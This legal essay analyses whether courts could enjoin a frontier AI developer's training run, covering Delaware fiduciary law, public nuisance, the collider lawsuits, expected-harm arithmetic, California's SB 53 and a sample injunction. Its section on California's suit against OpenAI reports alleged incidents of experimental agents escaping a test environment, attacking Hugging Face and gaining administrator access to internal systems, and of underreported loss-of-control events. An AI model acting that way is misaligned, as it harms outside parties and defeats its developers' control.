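Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A training run could create a very large one. Suppose A is worth $500 billion and the run would add $5 billion to its value, but has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out A and cost the rest of the world $10 trillion. A's expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $500 million, so the run is worth a net $4.5 billion to A's stockholders. The rest of the world's expected loss is $10 billion, so an investor who owned a share of everything would want A to stop.

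In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. Earlier Delaware judges had rarely said so because nobody had questioned it. Several Delaware Supreme Court decisions rested on the same assumption, so he could not have changed the rule.

Laster also doubted that a change would help. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that someone who owns every company in an industry may want them all to produce less and charge more, which would benefit the portfolio at customers' expense. An investor with shares in all five frontier developers might likewise want them to slow down because competition is expensive, whether or not slowing down made anyone safer.

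He took externalities seriously but thought regulators should deal with them. He concluded that corporate law was "the wrong tool for the job" of controlling harm to outsiders, because Delaware has only about a million people and a company that disliked its rules could incorporate in another state.

McRitchie lost because the directors owed him no such duty, not because Laster found a loss spread across the economy too vague to count. Meta objected that McRitchie could not show the economy had shrunk. Laster replied that this missed the point, because McRitchie claimed that portfolios were worth less than they would otherwise have been. A widely shared loss might therefore count in Delaware if somebody had promised to avoid it.

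The law professor Jeffrey Gordon, whose work McRitchie had cited, agreed with the result but criticized the reasoning. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), he argues that boards already run companies to suit diversified investors. For example, they avoid buying unrelated businesses because such investors prefer to spread their risks themselves. Gordon thinks a board may also choose to avoid harming outsiders, and judges should respect its choice. On this view, A's directors could have paused for the sake of global safety, and a stockholder who sued to make them keep training would probably have lost. But that freedom does not help a stockholder who wants a judge to order a pause.

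Strine, whose articles Laster relied on, offers another criticism. As a judge, Strine argued that people who want companies to behave better should ask for stronger regulation. Laster acknowledges that after retiring, Strine became more sympathetic to those who want to change corporate law itself. In 2021 Strine wrote that companies use their wealth to weaken the political process that is supposed to regulate them. If he is right, telling stockholders to wait for regulators is a poor answer. Strine still accepted, however, that Delaware directors owe their duties to investors in their own company.

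After *McRitchie*, A's stockholders can still argue that a disaster would harm A. A's expected loss in the example is $500 million, a twentieth of the expected loss to everyone else and a tenth of what the run would earn. If the judge counts only A's loss, the run looks like a good investment.

### When the charter protects outsiders

Laster explained that investors could get what McRitchie wanted by writing it into the company's charter. He drafted a purpose clause that would bar a company from any business that profited at the expense of the economy as a whole. If the directors violated the clause, a stockholder could ask a court to declare their actions void.

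This helps A's stockholders because it means investors can make harm to outsiders a matter of corporate law by agreeing in advance to treat it as one. Laster also cited authority that a charter can forbid particular acts, which supports the argument that A's clause limits the company's powers. But Meta's charter contained no such clause, so he did not need these remarks to decide the case, and another judge could disagree with them. A's stockholders would also need more than a declaration. A judge can treat a void contract as if nobody had signed it, but a model still exists after a judge declares its training run void.

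The public benefit statute protects outsiders less than its name suggests. It requires directors to weigh outsiders' interests, but they meet that duty if they are informed and disinterested and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A judge can't redo the balancing. A board that discussed a 0.1% risk of disaster and decided to accept it would probably pass this test.

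| What the charter says | What stockholders would have to prove | Would the judge have to estimate the danger to the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special, as at Meta | The directors breached a duty to investors in the company | No, except for its effect on the company |
| The board must weigh a public benefit | The board was uninformed or biased, or its decision was one no sensible person could approve | Only in an extreme case |
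| The company may not profit at the economy's expense | The run would do this | Yes |
| No training above a set level before evaluators verify the safeguards, as at A | A trained too early | Not to find a breach, though possibly when balancing the equities |

The last two clauses have similar aims but would lead to very different trials. Under Laster's clause, the parties would call economists and computer scientists to argue about the whole economy. Under A's clause, the judge only has to compare a date with a list of completed checks, because the drafters already settled the difficult question by deciding that training without the checks was too dangerous.

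Even so, A's clause protects outsiders only through A's stockholders. The stockholders could amend it, or those who sued could settle. Outsiders have no say in either decision, whether they live next to A's data center or on another continent, although a disaster might kill them.

The danger to outsiders could still matter when the judge balances the equities. If the judge read A's charter as the judge in *Musk v. OpenAI* read that company's founding documents, the stockholders could argue that protecting outsiders is part of what they bargained for. That would make the broken promise look more important, but it would also let A question whether stopping one developer would make outsiders any safer.

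### California's case for the public

The more people share a danger, the harder it usually is for any one of them to sue over it. A private person who sues over a public nuisance normally has to show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, though a public official does not.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its public benefit corporation in San Francisco Superior Court.

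The California Department of Justice's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is mainly about how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Bonta alleges that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately removes or omits them during experiments. In July, agents running on experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were already loose and misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

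He also describes attacks on databases of widely used code, on informational websites, and on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. In another incident, swarms of agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

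Bonta relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he uses it partly to argue that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. His public-nuisance claim addresses diffuse risk more directly. Bonta says that almost anything connected to the internet could be in danger the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), from his office, adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. McRitchie had made a similar complaint about Meta, but he was a stockholder asking for a new duty, whereas Bonta is a public official relying on an existing one.

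According to Xinhua, California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, repayment of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the violations. As described, these remedies don't require OpenAI to stop training entirely. OpenAI might be able to comply by building test environments that its agents can't escape and by monitoring the agents more closely.

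Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's response in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports on the attack, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

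The point about other laboratories could help either side. If none of them has solved the problem, OpenAI can argue that it was as careful as anyone could be, and that no judge should order a company to do something nobody knows how to do. But it is hard to call an accident unforeseeable when the whole industry had identified the problem. Other laboratories' difficulties also do not explain why OpenAI would need to run experiments in an environment that agents could escape. Bonta repeated his accusations in a November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

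His evidence is stronger on the kind of danger than on its size. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. The intrusion harmed an identifiable company and makes another one plausible, but the harm was far smaller than a disaster that kills thousands of people.

But a court can sometimes act before a disaster happens. Judges have long treated a large store of gunpowder in a town as a public nuisance even if it has never exploded. Bonta can argue that powerful agents in a leaky test environment are similar. OpenAI can answer that the danger of gunpowder is well understood, while experts disagree about how much damage an escaped agent could do.

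Delaware's attorney general could bring a similar case in the state's own courts. In *State ex rel. Jennings v. Monsanto* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court let the state sue over PCBs, toxic chemicals that had spread through its land and water, even though Monsanto had sold them long before. The decision shows that Delaware judges will hear a case about harm shared by a whole state. But the pollution had already happened, so they did not have to decide how likely a future disaster must be to count as harm.

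### Suing to prevent the end of the world

This question came up in 2008, when Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a particle that would convert the planet into strange matter. They sued several parts of the US government and CERN, the European physics laboratory that had built the collider and was about to start it.

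In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the plaintiffs relied on the environmental statute from the frost-bacteria case, which applies only to major federal projects. The United States had paid $531 million toward the collider, which cost at least $5.84 billion, and had no vote on CERN's council. Chief Judge Gillmor ruled that this was not enough to make the collider a major federal project, so she had no power to hear the case and dismissed it. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists" but belonged in the political process, and she did not call the plaintiffs' fears absurd.

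The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal for different reasons. Wagner had alleged only that the experiments might have bad consequences, and the judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury that lets someone sue. They added that winning would not help him. CERN controlled the collider, and Wagner had never properly served it with the lawsuit, so an order against the US government would have had "no impact" on the machine. The opinion is unpublished and sets no precedent even in the Ninth Circuit.

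A might cite this as a case where a federal court refused to act because someone else controlled the danger. But Wagner was suing a minor contributor to someone else's collider, while A's stockholders are suing the company that runs the system they are worried about. A better comparison would be a suit against CERN itself in a world with four other colliders of the same size, where an order would stop one source of danger and leave the other four.

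Other plaintiffs did no better in Europe. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Johnson (2009), describes their attempts to sue in Germany and in Switzerland, where a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons. No judge in any of these cases decided whether the collider was safe.

A's stockholders have better evidence of danger than Wagner had. CERN's safety group had found no basis for concern, and most physicists agreed. In AI, some warnings come from inside the companies. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. Agents have also escaped their developers' control, whereas nobody had seen a collider produce a black hole. A judge could find the threat credible without accepting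 any particular estimate of the risk.

### Likely harm and widely shared harm

A harm can be credible without being likely, however. In *Winter*, the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely. It rejected the Ninth Circuit's view that a possibility of such harm could be enough when the plaintiff had a strong case. Delaware's rule against speculative injury is similar. Read literally, these rules would defeat any plaintiff who relied on a 0.1% chance of harm, however terrible the harm.

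Yet the D.C. Circuit has accepted a much smaller risk when enough people shared it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Each person's chance of getting skin cancer because of the rule was roughly 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the rule would probably cause two to four of them to get skin cancer. The court held that this was enough for the group to sue.

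The US Supreme Court later became stricter. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Sierra Club argued that it could sue over a forestry rule because some of its 700,000 members would surely visit an affected forest. The Court disagreed and required the club to identify a particular member who would. Mank (2010) thought this requirement would matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous to plaintiffs in some environmental cases. He had argued elsewhere that judges should instead ask whether the threat is realistic.

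Skin cancer and an AI disaster are both diffuse risks, but the ozone rule would almost certainly give a few people cancer, though nobody could say who. A's run would most likely hurt nobody, with a small chance of hurting nearly everybody. The skin-cancer risk therefore satisfies a rule that harm must be likely, and the AI risk doesn't, even if A's run has the higher expected number of victims.

Judges have occasionally disregarded the odds of harm when lives were at stake. Johnson describes *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1946. A coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railroad feared that the mountainside would slide onto its tracks. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would have to happen at exactly the wrong moment to kill anyone. The appeals court reversed,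 saying that equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

If judges applied that sentence literally, they would have to close every railroad, since trains sometimes kill people even where there is no mine. The court could also easily picture the accident, because the trial judge had found a slide or subsidence probable, the tracks were directly below, and the railroad that sued was responsible for the passengers. A's stockholders should therefore describe an accident in similar detail, perhaps by showing which safeguard is missing, what the model can do without it, and who would be hurt first.

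They can also fall back on the missing verification, much as in *Heckler*, because that harm is certain if A keeps training.

### Multiplying a small chance by a huge loss

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, proposed a formula in which even unlikely harm could count. *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986) was a dispute between a manufacturer of surgical staplers and its distributor. Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

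P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant).

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge refuses the injunction, and H(defendant) is the harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. The formula compares the expected harm from two mistakes: leaving a plaintiff with a good case unprotected and stopping a defendant who did nothing wrong. Posner intended it as a summary of the existing test rather than a new one. It does not bind Delaware judges, who do not do this kind of arithmetic.

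The chance of a disaster is not P. It belongs inside H(plaintiff), because it affects how much harm the judge should expect. In the example, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $10 billion. Suppose the stockholders have an 80% chance of winning at trial, and a halt would cost A $2.5 billion:

| Whose loss counts as H(plaintiff) | Expected loss | Left side | Right side | Injunction? |
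|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside A | $10 billion | $8 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| A's stockholders only | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

The facts are identical in both rows. The result depends entirely on whether the judge may count harm to the rest of the world.

The judge should also count only the harm that the order would prevent. If rivals might cause the same disaster and stopping A removed just a tenth of the danger, the left side in the first row would fall to $800 million, and the injunction would still pass. With losses this large, even a fairly successful futility defense may not change the result, which is one reason to be suspicious of the method.

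Posner himself applied similar reasoning to an earlier collider on Long Island. As Johnson explains, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He assumed that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction in each of ten years. The expected loss was therefore $500 million. After adding the scientific benefits and subtracting the running costs, Posner concluded that the collider would leave the world about $100 million worse off.

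Johnson then raised the value of the research from $250 million a year, a figure Posner admitted he had "plucked" out of the air, to $350 million, and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. With these numbers, the collider would leave the world $1.1 billion better off. (Johnson seems to have omitted Posner's doubling for future generations, but including it would only reduce the gain to about $950 million.) Posner's guesses would support closing the collider and Johnson's would support running it, though neither set is obviously more reasonable.

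The value of a life is an even bigger problem. Studies of dangerous jobs suggest that workers value their own lives at about $5 million. Posner used $50,000 because he thought people demand proportionately less money to accept very tiny risks. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. At $5 million each, the lives of everyone in the world at the time come to $30 quadrillion, and counting everyone who might live before the sun destroys the Earth raises the total to a number with 25 digits. If human extinction is an infinite loss, as one might reasonably say, then any risk of it above zero, even one in a trillion, has an infinite expected cost.

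A judge has other reasons to distrust these calculations. Nobody has records of past AI disasters from which to calculate the 0.1%, and an expert who chose 0.01% instead would cut the expected loss to $1 billion. A's own expert might also testify that the new model has a 0.1% chance of leading to medical discoveries worth $10 trillion that nobody else would make. The expected gain would then cancel out the expected loss, and the judge would have learned nothing about the training run. And if a tiny chance of an enormous loss always justified an order, anyone with a frightening enough theory could stop any experiment.

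Johnson thinks a judge who cannot check the physics behind an extreme risk can still examine the people who did. The judge might ask whether their theory could be defective, and whether they made mistakes, believed each other too easily, or had something to gain. The last question was awkward in the collider case, because almost every physicist qualified to testify depended on such machines for a career.

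This approach suits A's case. A judge cannot calculate the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, but can find out whether A's evaluators finished their work and, if not, why not and who decided to start without them. If A's executives overruled a specific warning, that would be a better reason to worry than any expected-value calculation. If the only thing missing was a signature on a completed test, the danger would look small even though the breach was clear.

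### What California counts as a catastrophe

A legislature can make the judge's task easier by deciding in advance which risks are serious. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as enacted in 2025, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

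The model also has to do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition makes the risk easier to recognize in at least two ways. A developer can no longer dismiss loss of control as science fiction when a state has written it into law. The thresholds are also low enough for a court to understand, since fifty deaths is the scale of a bad train crash, which is familiar to judges. A's stockholders would find it much easier to prove a realistic chance of a $1 billion cyberattack than of human extinction, and they would avoid most of the problems with enormous numbers.

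But the definition does not establish how likely such an incident is in a particular training run, and experts could still disagree about whether a risk is "foreseeable and material." The definition mainly determines what developers must assess and report under the law, which does not prohibit training a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A could argue that California's lawmakers considered this danger and chose disclosure over a ban, but, as with the bill in Congress, that does not excuse A from following its own charter.

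SB 53 could also give stockholders a claim in Delaware that does not depend on A's unusual clause. In *McRitchie*, Laster stressed that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware company while knowingly making it break the law for profit. If A's directors knowingly ignored the safety framework that California requires the company to follow, stockholders could sue them for disloyalty, though not for the statute's penalties. They would have to prove that the violation occurred and that the directors knew about it, but not that the directors owed a duty to the whole world.

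## Can an order be drafted to meet these objections?

A judge who thinks A has probably broken its charter can issue a limited order instead of stopping A indefinitely or doing nothing. The order can end on a set date or event, exempt some of A's work, or let A return to court if its rivals' progress changes the facts. Each of these limits addresses one of A's objections, but most have drawbacks.

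### Stopping until evaluators finish

Florida's proposed halt on new OpenAI model development would last only until additional safety measures are in place, according to Kveglis (2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). A's stockholders could specify more precisely what would end a halt, because A's charter already lists the safeguards.

This condition mainly answers the public-interest defense. The public waits only as long as the evaluators need, and A can shorten the wait by working faster. The judge should word the order as a ban that ends once the evaluators verify the safeguards, not as a mandatory command to finish them.

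The drawback is that a great deal depends on the evaluators. They might be slow, or A might look for lenient ones, so the order should name them and specify what they must be able to see. The Attorney General of California alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If A treated its evaluators that way, they could not verify anything and the halt would continue.

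### A short halt before an early trial

The Court of Chancery can hold a trial quickly. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase, McCormick scheduled the trial for October. A similar timetable would limit A's halt to about three months and make it much harder for A to claim that the country would fall permanently behind. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, the judge offered an early trial instead of an injunction, but an early trial alone would not be enough here if A could finish its training run first.

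A short halt is less useful against the futility defense, because three months may not make the world much safer, especially if A's researchers can make up the lost time afterwards. The stockholders should therefore defend it as a way to keep the dispute alive until the judge can decide it. Both sides' lawyers would also have only a few weeks to test difficult technical evidence.

The judge could issue an even more limited order that requires only advance notice. In a 2013 dispute over who controlled a company, the Court of Chancery preferred an order that let the managers take unusual steps after giving the other side seven days' notice, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Provides Guidelines On Standstill Orders*. Such an order would suit a developer that had not yet started training. A has already started, so notice would help only if A stopped and later wanted to resume.

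### A halt that lapses when a rival catches up

A judge worried about futility might let A resume training once a rival passes the capability level in A's charter. A could then no longer object that the order stops it from training while others have models above that level.

But a judge who includes this clause accepts the substitution argument in advance, and whether that is sensible depends on the kind of danger. If the harm begins when any developer reaches a certain capability, the order can prevent little once a rival gets there, so letting A resume adds little risk. If each model is a separate danger, A's run adds as much risk as before. In the earlier example with five developers at 2% each, letting A resume raises the chance of a disaster from 7.8% to 9.6%, regardless of who reached the level first.

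The clause would also give A a reason to help its rivals advance. A could publish its methods, license its technology or rent out its spare chips, and then cite its rivals' progress as grounds for ending the halt. Rivals might hide what their models can do to keep A stopped for longer, which would leave the public less informed about dangerous models.

A's charter has no exception for rivals, so a judge who wrote one into the order would be adding a term that the stockholders never approved. A better order would let A ask the judge to change it when a rival catches up, and would require A to prove that the halt no longer does any good.

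### Exceptions for existing services and government work

An exception for existing models takes almost nothing away from the stockholders, because the charter never barred A from running them. Hospitals and businesses could keep the services they already use. The nonprofits suing five developers in San Francisco have taken a similar approach. They want to bar systems more capable than the developers' most advanced ones as of November 12, 2026, the day they sued (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

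The nonprofits also want to ban AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own. Such a ban would make it harder for a developer to use the halt to prepare a faster start afterwards. A's stockholders probably couldn't get one, because A's charter restricts training but doesn't mention research, and Delaware judges tend to keep an injunction within the promise it enforces. In a 2009 case about a promise not to compete, the Court of Chancery barred competition only for the period in the agreement, as Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report* notes.

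Government work is harder to exempt than it was in the BlackBerry case, because the training run itself creates part of the danger. The judge could let A train the model for one named program and forbid A to share it with anyone else. That would keep the model off the market but would not protect anyone if the model escaped during training. The exception should therefore require proof of a specific need, such as the Navy's explanation in *Winter* of how each sonar limit would affect its exercises.

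### Paying instead of stopping

A might offer money instead. The best-known American case is from New York and does not bind a Delaware judge. According to the trial judge's opinion in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (Herzberg 1967), Atlantic Cement spent more than $40 million on a plant near Albany, one of the largest cement plants of its time, and began production in September 1962. Dirt, smoke and vibration from the plant damaged the neighbors' land. The trial judge found a nuisance but refused to stop the plant because of the company's investment and the plant's benefit to the public, as the law-review comment *Judicially Licensed Pollution* explains. He put the neighbors' permanent losses at $185,000 in total.

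Under New York's existing rule, the neighbors should have won an injunction. Courts there stopped any nuisance that did substantial damage, even if the order would cost the defendant far more than the damage. They had enforced the rule against a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to protect one downstream farmer, whose damage of about $100 a year counted as substantial.

The state's highest court abandoned that rule by four votes to one in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (Bergan 1970). Judge Bergan, writing for the majority, noted that the plant represented more than $45 million of investment and employed over 300 people. The court granted an injunction that would end once Atlantic paid the neighbors for all past and future losses. After that, neither they nor anyone who later bought their land could sue over the dust.

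Bergan considered giving Atlantic 18 months to solve its dust problem and closing the plant if it failed. He rejected this partly because better dust control would depend on research by the cement industry worldwide, at a pace "beyond control of defendant". If the whole industry had found no solution after 18 months, he wrote, a court would be "hard put to close down this one cement plant". He also expected Atlantic to keep asking for more time. He thought air pollution in general was a problem for government, and public agencies remained free to bring their own cases.

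Judge Jasen dissented and would have set the 18-month deadline. He thought the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" for a fee. Atlantic already had the most modern dust-control equipment available, but Jasen saw no reason it couldn't develop something better in that time. The company had chosen to build there knowing people lived nearby. He also objected to letting a private company permanently damage other people's land for its own profit.

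The judges disagreed about incentives too. Bergan expected the threat of damages to encourage cement companies to do more research, while Jasen thought Atlantic would lose its reason to improve once it had paid. Jasen seems right about Atlantic, since one payment covered all its future dust. Bergan's point makes more sense for companies that had not yet been sued.

A would quote Bergan if its missing safeguard depended on research that no laboratory had completed. But Bergan did not accept a futility defense. Closing the plant would have cleaned the neighbors' air, whatever other cement companies did. Atlantic had also never promised to install equipment that didn't exist, whereas A agreed not to train without certain safeguards.

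The timing also differs. Under Jasen's order, the plant would have kept running for 18 months, and then a judge would have had to close it. A's halt would start immediately and end when the safeguards were ready, so no judge would face a difficult decision on the last day. But if the research failed, A could not train the model until it persuaded its stockholders to amend the charter.

### Can money make up for a catastrophe?

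Bergan could set damages for dust on land, but nobody can compensate people who have died, and a developer could not afford to compensate the survivors of a very large disaster. In the earlier example, A was worth $500 billion and the rest of the world stood to lose $10 trillion. Selling all of A would cover 5% of that loss, and the disaster would have wiped out the company anyway. Delaware's exception for defendants who cannot pay should therefore help the stockholders.

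Insurance may not be enough. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI cite Anthropic's November warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

A judge could instead make A pay for the risk in advance. In the same example, A would owe $10 billion, twice what the run would earn, so it would presumably stop voluntarily. But the judge would have to trust the estimate of the risk, and nobody would know which people to pay.

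Damages also work badly when a company owes them to its own stockholders. If A pays all its stockholders, they mostly receive their own money. A could instead offer to buy out only those who object, at the value their shares had before the breach. That would be a fairly good remedy for investors who don't want to profit from an unverified model, and A's lawyers should probably propose it. It would not help investors who wanted to keep owning a company that honors the clause, or anyone outside A.

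### A sample order for Developer A

An order along these lines would use most of the limits above:

1. A may not train any model above the capability level stated in this paragraph.
2. The halt ends seven days after A sends the stockholders' lawyers a report in which the named evaluators confirm every safeguard listed in this paragraph.
3. Trial will start within 90 days. The order ends when the judge decides the case, or after 120 days unless the judge renews it.
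4. A may run, sell and study its existing models, and train less capable ones.
5. If a rival releases a model with the same dangerous abilities, A may ask the judge to end the halt. A must prove that the models match, that the halt no longer prevents harm, and that A did not help the rival catch up. The halt continues until the judge rules.
6. If a federal agency swears that a named program needs the new model by a certain date, the judge will hear the agency in private within seven days.
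7. The order binds A, its officers, employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them.

| Clause | Against the futility defense | Against the public-interest defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt | Strong if the stockholders sue over the promise, uncertain if they sue over global safety | Weak alone, because it causes whatever delay the public suffers |
| 2. Verification | Strong on the promise, because only A can break it | Strong, unless nobody can build a listed safeguard |
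| 3. Early trial | Weak as a safety measure, but it keeps the dispute alive | Strong, because the public waits about four months at most unless the judge renews the order |
| 4. Permitted work | Slightly harmful, because A can prepare to catch up | Strong for existing customers |
| 5. Rivals | Fairly strong, because A must prove futility when the facts change | Little effect |
| 6. Government | Harmful if the judge allows the run | Strong against a specific need, irrelevant to general claims about the country |
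| 7. Who must obey | Stops A from moving the run to a partner, but leaves rivals alone | Little effect |

The first two clauses set out the capability level and the safeguards in full because an injunction has to be specific. Tennessee has a similar requirement. Its *Rule 65.02. Requisites of Restraining Order or Injunction* forbids a judge to describe the banned act by referring to another document. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Exactly Which Trade Secrets Am I Enjoined From Using*, explains that a judge may still copy the document's wording into the order. Copying will not help if the charter itself is vague. If the charter requires only "adequate monitoring", A could violate the spirit of the order and a judge could not hold it in contempt.

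The stockholders would also have to post security, money that A could claim if the judge was wrong to stop it. A might demand $2.5 billion, its cost from the halt in the earlier example, which few investors could provide. A would have to support that figure with facts, and the exceptions in clause 4 and the time limit in clause 3 should reduce it. A large bond could still be more likely than either defense to end the case.

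### The rivals remain free

Clause 7 extends the order about as far as a judge can. In Texas, *Rule 683. Form and Scope of Injunction or Restraining Order* (1984) limits an order to the parties, the people who work for them, and others who actively join in after learning of the order. Delaware's rule is similar.

Whether an order binds outsiders can matter when a company tries to move something out of the court's reach. In a dispute before the Delaware Court of Chancery, Stream TV accused its opponent, SeeCubic, of working with an outside creditor to transfer shares that the court had ordered SeeCubic to return. Similarly, a cloud company that knew of an order to stop training and continued the developer's run on its behalf could be in contempt.

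The limit is much less helpful once something has left the defendant's control. According to LexPlug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc*, a publisher had sold nearly 6,000 copies of a book about *Star Trek* to independent distributors before a federal court ordered it to stop. Continuing to sell copies they already owned did not by itself mean the distributors were acting in concert with the publisher. The stockholders would have the same problem if A had given customers its model's weights before the order.

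Independent rivals are even further outside the order's reach. They have their own models and don't need A's help, so they can keep training even if they know the order's exact terms. Better wording cannot change this, and A's stockholders have no charter claim against the rivals.

The judge also should not order A to persuade its rivals to stop. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development. A could face the same accusation if it obeyed an order to negotiate a joint halt.
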